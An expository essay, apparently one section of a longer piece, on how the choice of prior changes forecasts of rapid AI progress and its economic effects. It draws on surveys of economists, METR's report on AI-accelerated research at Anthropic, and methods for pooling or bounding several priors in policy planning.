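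Switching from the analogy prior to the uniform prior raises the economists' figure by 0.5 points. Keeping the same prior but using AI experts instead of economists raises the figure by 0.8 to 1.2 points.

The choice of prior becomes important again if rapid progress would transform the economy. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15% a year. Replacing the economists' 3.3% for 2025–2029 with 15% gives expected growth of 6.5% under the uniform prior, 4.1% under the survey prior and 2.8% under the analogy prior. These figures are too high as forecasts because 15% is the growth rate at the end of the period, not the five-year average. The extreme scenario also assumes that people put AI to work, while the rapid scenario assumes only that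 they could.

The prior also matters more for extreme outcomes than for averages. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and found about a 14% chance that labour force participation would be below 45% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. If we assume, for simplicity, that such a collapse can happen only if progress is rapid, its overall probability is 0.7% under the analogy prior, 2% under the survey prior and 4.8% under the uniform prior. The choice of prior therefore matters more to a government deciding how much unemployment insurance it might one day need than to one estimating average tax revenue.

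### What the economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues also tested Cunningham's 2025 claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. They measured disagreement using variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because it can be split into parts that add up to the total.

For several outcomes, each economist gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, once for the rapid scenario and once without assuming any scenario. The researchers fitted a distribution to each set of three percentiles. They used these two distributions and the economist's probability of rapid progress to work out what the economist must have believed about slow and moderate progress combined. They discarded results that implied a negative variance, pooled the rest and divided the total variance into four parts.

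| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |

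Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement. For growth, disagreement about what AI would do to the economy contributes about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. The standard deviations are about 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points of growth, respectively.

The second figure is so small because the economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of only about 8 percentage points, and average growth is only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. Multiplying 8% by one point gives 0.08 points. If the economists all agreed that rapid progress meant 15% growth, the same disagreement about its probability would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, more than the 0.6 from the other source.

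So Cunningham could be right about the disagreement between sceptics and people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues could also be right about the economists they surveyed. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry.

The method treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, which is a weakness because the economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress is. The middle half of them gave it probabilities from 17% to 60%. The method counts the resulting differences in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. But the conditional forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart, so by a rough calculation these differences account for about a tenth of the second row.

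Karger and colleagues mention another problem that is harder to measure. Two economists may both assume rapid progress but imagine different AI systems, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. The participants' written explanations suggest that this effect was not large, since those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

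A second survey supports their conclusion. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a shorter version of the questions. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice as much as in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both surveys.

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. The survey also contains a clear disagreement about values, which agreeing on a prior would not settle. Economists and the public made almost identical forecasts of growth to 2030, but 57% of the public and only 14% of economists supported a federal job guarantee.

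### Two answers from the same forecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the gap between what people believed and what a model calculated from their beliefs was much larger. The numbers are now dated, because participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

In May 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, an interactive model of when transformative AI will arrive. The model uses scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve when trained with more computing power, to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need. It then calculates when developers will have enough. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar replaced three of Epoch AI's inputs with the tournament participants' forecasts and kept the rest of the model unchanged.

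| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Annual growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Annual improvement in algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
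| Participants' own answer for 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending is the input that matters most. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the probability from 76% to 53%, which divides the odds by only about 3. The superforecasters' own answer is 3.75%, which divides the odds by a further 29, even though the inputs behind the 53% came from the same group of people. That factor of 29 is about three times the factor between the odds under the uniform and analogy priors for rapid progress.

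The two figures describe slightly different events. The direct question defined transformative AI as world economic output rising more than 15% above its previous record within a year, while the model mainly calculates when developers will have enough computing power. A superforecaster could accept the 53% and still answer 3.75% if they thought enough computing power had only about a 7% chance of leading to such growth by 2070. For the experts, the corresponding figure is 25%. The economists in the later survey reasoned similarly when they combined very capable AI with growth of 3.3%.

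The superforecasters may instead have thought that Epoch AI had greatly underestimated the computing power needed, or they may never have worked out what their forecasts of spending and algorithms implied. We can't tell which from the published figures, and each explanation requires a different correction.

The direct answer is a better prior for explosive growth by 2070 than the model's output, because a prior should express what someone believes. Hadshar warns against reading the model's output as the forecasters' overall view, since that output also depends on Epoch AI's assumptions. However, people are bad at stating small probabilities, and a direct answer of 3.75% doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

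The model's output is easier to update than the 3.75%, which can be revised only by asking the superforecasters again. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but according to Sam Altman, GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million by 2023. A modeller can correct that input and run the model again. Neither the model's output nor the 3.75% would work as a prior for AI progress by 2030, because both are estimates for 2070.

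### A forecast that moved because the model changed

The AI Futures Project publishes its models and explains its revisions in unusual detail, so readers can see what caused each one. In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, its April scenario. The new model put the median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later. The group says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

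The group's breakdown uses a demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", which would give an AI company the equivalent of 30 copies of each of its programmers, each as good as the company's best programmer and working 30 times as fast. With every input at its median, the old model put this milestone in January 2027 and the new model put it in December 2031.

| Change | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|
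| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years | Structure |
| The model now includes computing power for experiments | About 1 year | Structure |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year | Inputs |
| Measured progress was slower than expected | 0.6 years | Evidence |
| Other inputs | About 0.4 years | Inputs |

Structure here means the equations that turn inputs into a date. The old equations implied that if AI permanently doubled researchers' output, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The group had not noticed that this ignored diminishing returns to research. Another part of the two-year delay comes from fixing a bug in the old model's estimate of the speed-up from AI systems more capable than today's but less capable than the superhuman coder.

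The evidence in the table also covers only the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, and leaves out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% reliability. Including that result would probably have made the evidence contribute even less to the delay.

A better prior on the inputs could not have prevented the error. A Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs but not the equations, so even a wide range of dates doesn't account for a mistake in the equations. Eli Lifland allowed for such mistakes more crudely, with what was in effect a prior on the model being wrong. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, because he suspected that the model had faults he didn't know about. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

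The choice of curve alone can move a forecast by years. The new model normally assumes that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do takes less time than the last. With Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, assuming a constant doubling time instead delays the predicted automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If that doubling time is set to four months, roughly the recent pace, the predicted date is 2030. The data so far fit more than one curve, so the modeller has to choose partly on theoretical grounds.

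New data can also account for most of the change in a forecast. The AI Futures Project mentions that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which came after his work on semi-informative priors, originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changing a model's structure can have little effect on its forecast. When the AI Futures Project extended its own model in August 2026, its dates hardly changed, though the group felt somewhat more confident in them.

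### A forecast that moved because of one report

In November 2026, Lifland moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can do all of AI research without people, from about 2030 to 2027. The main cause was new evidence, and he and his colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic as the most important reason.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, including unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

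According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to progress accelerating in this way. Observing something thought this unlikely can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose Kokotajlo had given 5% to the hypothesis that AI was about to speed up its own development sharply, and thought this would produce the observed acceleration 40% of the time. Bayes' rule would then multiply the 5% by 40/4, giving 50%. The 5% and the 40% are invented for illustration.

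How far the date then moves depends on the model's structure. Suppose a milestone is six years away at the old pace of progress, and the pace has just doubled.

| What happens to the pace next | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| It returns to normal after one year | 5 years |
| It stays at double the old pace | 3 years |
| It doubles again after a year | 2 years |

All three rows start from the same measurement. If the pace stays constant and the measurement varies instead, the ends of METR's confidence interval give 4 years and about 2.1 years. The forecaster's assumption about the future pace therefore matters at least as much here as the uncertainty in the measurement.

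METR's report also contains some evidence about which row is right. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that recent gains came largely from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and that progress would slow once they could no longer expand it so quickly. That is a reason to expect the first row. But METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration it measured. It also found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Both findings make an early return to the old pace less likely, although a year without bottlenecks would not establish the third row.

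Another of METR's figures is a reason not to assume too strong a feedback loop. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress had only about doubled. The estimates come from informal polls and interviews and may be far too high. The measured progress also covers a full year, most of it before that model existed. But if the employees are even roughly right, much of the extra output does not turn into better AI, which supports the group's decision in December to weaken that link in its model.

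Mowshowitz accepts METR's findings but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and his colleagues think one is likely by then, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Since they are using the same report, more measurements of the past year are unlikely to resolve their disagreement. They would learn more from comparing what they expected before the report and how long they think the acceleration will last.

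## Combining priors, or reporting a range

After updating on METR's finding, rapid progress has a probability of 57% under the uniform prior, 30% under the survey prior and 14% under the analogy prior. A forecaster who finds all three priors defensible can combine them into one or report all three results.

### Mixing the priors

The easiest way to combine priors is to average them, which statisticians call linear pooling. Weighting the three priors equally gives a probability of 47% for slow progress, 35% for moderate and 17% for rapid. Updating this average with the likelihoods of 1:2:4 raises the probability of rapid progress to about 37%.

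Someone who updates each prior separately and then averages the three posteriors gets only 34%. The gap arises because the finding also changes how much weight each prior should have. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) illustrates this with two equally expert racegoers. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. Once they learn that she won, it makes sense to trust Daniel more about today's race.

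The decision theorist Howard Raiffa worked out how much the evidence changes each prior's weight. The new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that prior, which here is proportional to the likelihood averaged over the prior.

| Prior | Old weight | Average likelihood | New weight | Rapid progress after the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 2.33 | 41% | 57% |
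| Survey | 33% | 1.89 | 34% | 30% |
| Analogy | 33% | 1.40 | 25% | 14% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 37% again. The same mechanism explains why Marvel and Webb's mixture of two climate experts' views ended up close to the view of the expert who had found the evidence less surprising.

The uniform prior gains weight because it gave rapid progress 33%, more than the other two did, not because it is vague. With the opposite evidence, a ratio of 4:2:1, its weight would fall to 28% and the analogy prior's would rise to 40%. Even proof that progress is rapid would raise the uniform prior's weight only to 64%, because the weights would then be in proportion to the 33%, 14% and 5% that the priors gave to that scenario. Some of the gain also comes from how the forecaster drew up the list of scenarios. If the forecaster had split slow progress into two scenarios,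 the uniform prior's weight would have risen only to 38%.

Mixing the priors is the right method for someone who thinks one of them is correct but doesn't know which. It still requires starting weights, like the ones Davidson set by intuition for his ways of counting trials. If the analogy prior gets 60% of the weight and the others get 20% each, the final probability of rapid progress falls from 37% to 30%.

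Elkin and Pettigrew also give an argument for linear pooling that suits a panel which has to publish one set of probabilities. If the published set is not a weighted average of the members' own probabilities, then under standard measures of accuracy there is another set that every member expects to be more accurate.

### Pooling geometrically

In geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, the forecaster multiplies the three priors for each scenario, takes the cube root and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. This gives a probability of 49% for slow progress, 37% for moderate progress and 14% for rapid progress. Updating on METR's finding raises the probability of rapid progress to 32%.

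Here the order makes no difference, since pooling the three posteriors also gives 32%. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) consider this an important advantage when everyone receives the same new information. Without this property, someone could influence a panel's conclusion by choosing whether to release a finding before or after the panel combines its opinions.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that geometric pooling has typically done better than linear pooling on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. That evidence comes from pooling people's forecasts, so it is weaker support for pooling a survey with a uniform prior, which is nobody's considered opinion. Geometric pooling's sensitivity to very low probabilities is also as risky here as it is with survey answers, since one prior with an unjustifiably tiny probability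 can sharply lower the pooled result.

Another weakness is that the result depends on how the outcomes are divided into scenarios. Suppose two people both give rapid progress 50%. One divides the rest into 49% for moderate and 1% for slow, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their three probabilities geometrically raises rapid progress to 78%, although neither has new evidence. The effect is small in the worked example, where merging slow and moderate progress into "not rapid" lowers the result from 32% to 31%.

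Linear pooling passes this test but fails the test of order. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can pass both, though Elkin and Pettigrew's account allows the trivial exception of giving one person all the weight. Some statisticians reply that a pooled distribution needn't behave like a belief because nobody holds it. That is reasonable when the pool summarizes a panel, but it doesn't apply when a forecaster adopts the pool as their own prior.

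The choice between these two methods changes the probability of rapid progress by five percentage points, while the highest and lowest of the separate results are 43 points apart. The choice would matter much more for a scenario to which one prior gives almost no probability.

### When the priors share information

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people who interpret the same information differently. For people who each have separate information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root. Suppose several climate experts initially doubt a claim, and each becomes 90% sure of it because of evidence that none of the others have seen. The group should be more than 90% sure, because together they have more evidence than any one of them.

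Combining the three AI priors this way gives rapid progress a probability of less than 2% before METR's finding and about 5% after it, below even the analogy prior's 14%. The uniform prior has no effect. The probability is so low because the calculation treats the survey and the analogies as two independent reasons to doubt rapid progress.

The expert-survey and historical-analogy priors almost certainly aren't independent. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey based their growth forecasts partly on earlier technologies such as electrification, and they may well have thought of the same cases when they judged how fast AI would improve. Multiplying the two priors would then count the history of electrification twice.

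Averaging has a milder version of this problem. Suppose half of the survey prior comes from historical analogies and half from what the economists know about AI. Equal weights on the three priors then give the analogies a total weight of one half (one third directly and one sixth through the survey). To bring that total back to one third, the forecaster would have to give the survey prior a weight of two thirds, the uniform prior one third and the analogy prior zero. The final probability of rapid progress is then 40% instead of 37%. The even split within the survey prior is invented, but a survey could ask respondents what they based their answers on.

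Wilson and colleagues use explanations of this kind in a method called Bayesian reconciliation. A decision-maker starts with their own prior and treats the experts' answers as data. The model groups experts who gave similar reasons and assumes that answers are more strongly correlated within a group than between groups, so ten people who all cite electrification count for much less than ten independent experts. The result represents the decision-maker's own belief, while an equally weighted average, according to Wilson and colleagues, has no such clear meaning. They tested the method on 45 earlier studies, and it did better than individual experts and equal weighting on a standard measure of accuracy. Because the method starts from the decision-maker's prior, it can't settle which prior to use.

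### Reporting a range

A forecaster who doesn't want to combine the priors can update each one and report the lowest and highest results, here 14–57%. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes robust Bayesian analysis as using such a range to check a main prior, which is the best one the forecaster can form with the time and ability available. Advocates of imprecise probability instead use the whole set of priors to represent what the forecaster believes, without choosing a main one.

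The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard rule for updating such a set: update every member separately. It also notes that the lowest and highest values leave out information. After METR's finding, the ranges are 14–50% for slow progress, 29–50% for moderate and 14–57% for rapid. A reader who sees only these ranges might think that 14% slow, 50% moderate and 36% rapid was one of the possibilities, but no mixture of the three priors produces it, so it is better to publish the separate results as well.

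The range narrows with enough data. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of priors to judge whether test scenarios for self-driving cars resemble real roads, and explains the idea with a coin. The priors put the chance of heads between 33% and 67%. After five heads and seven tails, the paper's formula gives a range of 39–50% (the paper prints 48% for the upper end). Ten times as many flips with the same share of heads would narrow it to 41–43%. The paper treats a wide range as a sign that more data are needed, which is good advice for road tests, but AI forecasters can't collect repeated observations of the years to 2030.

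The philosopher Peter Walley argued that probabilities should be imprecise when there is little evidence about a claim. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes this view to argue against it. A forecaster who uses a range can miss a certain profit. On Walley's interpretation, the bottom of the range sets the most someone will pay for a bet. A forecaster with a range of 14–57% would pay at most $14 for a ticket worth $100 if progress is rapid, and at most $43 for a ticket worth $100 if it isn't. If the first ticket is offered for $40 today and the second for $50 tomorrow, the forecaster refuses both, although buying both would guarantee a $10 profit. Anyone with a single probability would have bought at least one. A forecaster who sees both offers together avoids the mistake, because the pair makes $10 under every prior, but governments often have to make related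 decisions months or years apart.

The range can also be too wide to be useful. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an expert who knows how a panel reports its views can give an extreme answer and stretch the range to something like 1–99%. Their basic rules for building the set have no way to give that expert less weight. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses the related problem of a set with so many priors that evidence never changes the range. For example, the range for the set of all possible priors stays at 0–100%.

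A range of probabilities is enough to settle some decisions but not others. The $1 billion precaution is worth buying under all three priors if it would save $10 billion. If it would save $4 billion, it is worth buying only when the scenario's probability is above 25%, which lies inside the range, so the forecaster needs a further rule. Under the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, any option that is best under at least one prior is permissible, so the government may buy the precaution or not. A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. That loss is $2.3 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it, so under this rule the government should buy it. Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, examined how rules like Levi's might apply to climate policy and reached largely negative conclusions.

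### Belief and plausibility instead of probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines that you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four might. If you assume the unseen faces are like the ones you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

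In Lohn's terms, 1/6 is the Belief, which measures the evidence for a claim, and 4/6 is the Plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against it. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Curry preferred for climate sensitivity. In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, we have learned nothing about him.

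Lohn represents an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability of a catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so very different views can produce the same probability. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance gets 25%, and so does one with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance.

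Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics at 0.1%. Both groups could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would then assign 0.4995 to the case against catastrophe and 0.5 to ignorance, while the worried group would assign 0.0015 and 0.998. They would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Nobody asked the two groups for these numbers, and judging by their written arguments, Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably did differ.

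Separating Belief from Plausibility avoids the main defect of the uniform prior, which is that its probabilities change when a scenario is split. Someone who knows nothing about three scenarios has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1 in each, and these values stay the same if slow progress is split in two. But the defect returns when the forecaster needs a probability to act on, because they must decide how to divide the ignorance, which amounts to choosing a prior. For the die, dividing the ignorance in proportion to the faces already seen gives 33%, while dividing it evenly between star and blank gives 42%.

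Combining experts also requires choices. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and calculates what they believe together.

| What the analyst assumes about the experts | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 85% and 80% are ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| The other 85% and 80% are evidence against | Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.04 |
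| The same | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| The same, with 30% reliability | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules both multiply the experts' numbers, but they handle contradictions differently. If one expert gives catastrophe a 15% probability, the other gives it 20%, and neither assigns any weight to ignorance, they contradict each other in 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 29%, of the combined weight. Dempster's rule discards this 29% and rescales the rest, while Yager's adds it to ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling.

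The same two answers therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. This spread is about as wide as the one between the analogy and uniform priors before any evidence, so the method doesn't make the result less dependent on the analyst. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and results is an important shortcoming, and says his main aim is to describe risk better rather than to measure it more accurately. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of the rules, is that policymakers should keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. An expert who gives rapid progress a 5% probability because history contains good evidence against it should change their mind more slowly than one who gives 5% because they have hardly any evidence.

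### Planning without a single forecast

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to stop debating precise probabilities and use forecasts to structure scenarios. They recommend concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. Governments already plan for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without agreeing on how likely either is.

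Sarma and colleagues separate policies that make sense no matter when advanced AI arrives from those that depend on the date. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful in any scenario. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. They would base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do. Help for workers can follow observed job losses, provided that governments build the necessary programmes in advance.

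The obvious objection is that planners with limited budgets can't rank preparations without some idea of how likely each scenario is. Even calling a scenario "plausible" implies an unstated minimum probability. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present needs, and that one can justify almost any amount of spending by arguing that being unprepared would be worse than being overprepared. Their advice that security policy should assume the shorter plausible timelines rests on a comparison of costs. If being caught unprepared costs 20 times as much as preparing, preparation is worthwhile when the scenario's probability is above 5%, and someone has to judge whether it is.

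An example shows how much planners need to know. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. One saves $10 billion if progress is rapid, and the other saves $5 billion if progress is slow.

| Prior, after METR's finding | Expected saving from the programme for rapid progress | Expected saving from the programme for slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $5.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
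| Survey | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Analogy | $1.4 billion | $2.5 billion |

To rank the programmes, planners need to judge whether rapid progress is at least half as likely as slow progress. They don't need precise probabilities for this, but describing the scenarios more vividly won't settle it. RAND's advice is sound for deciding which scenarios to prepare for and for finding measures that help in all of them, but planners will find it hard to avoid using probabilities when those measures compete for the same money.

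Sarma and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which developments would make planners reconsider, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They warn against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little. A forecaster can make such a trigger more useful by stating how much it would change the probabilities, and under which prior.

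### What to report

A forecaster who publishes a scenario model can let readers check the effect of the prior by reporting a few things:

- the partition, including anything it leaves out
- where the prior came from and when
- the result under each defensible prior
- the Bayes factor at which the conclusion changes

For the precaution with a threshold of 25%, the worked example would look like this.

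| Prior | Source and date | Rapid progress before and after | Bayes factor needed to reach 25% | Bayes factor of METR's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal probability for three scenarios; no date | 33%, then 57% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Survey | Economists, October 2025 to February 2026 | 14%, then 30% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Analogy | Illustrative figures, with no count of past cases | 5%, then 14% | 6.3 | 3.2 |

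The economists began answering the survey in October 2025, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up since then. Some of the economists may already have noticed the start of the acceleration when they answered. In that case, the factor of 2.6 is a little too high for the survey prior.

The last two columns show how easily the decision could change. With the survey prior, the precaution is only just worth taking. If the forecaster also accepts Naam's data on how AI performs in real work, the combined Bayes factor falls to about 1.6 and the probability to 20%, below the threshold. With the uniform prior, the probability stays well above the threshold, at 44%. The equal mixture of all three priors gives 26%, so close to the threshold that a forecaster should say the decision could go either way.
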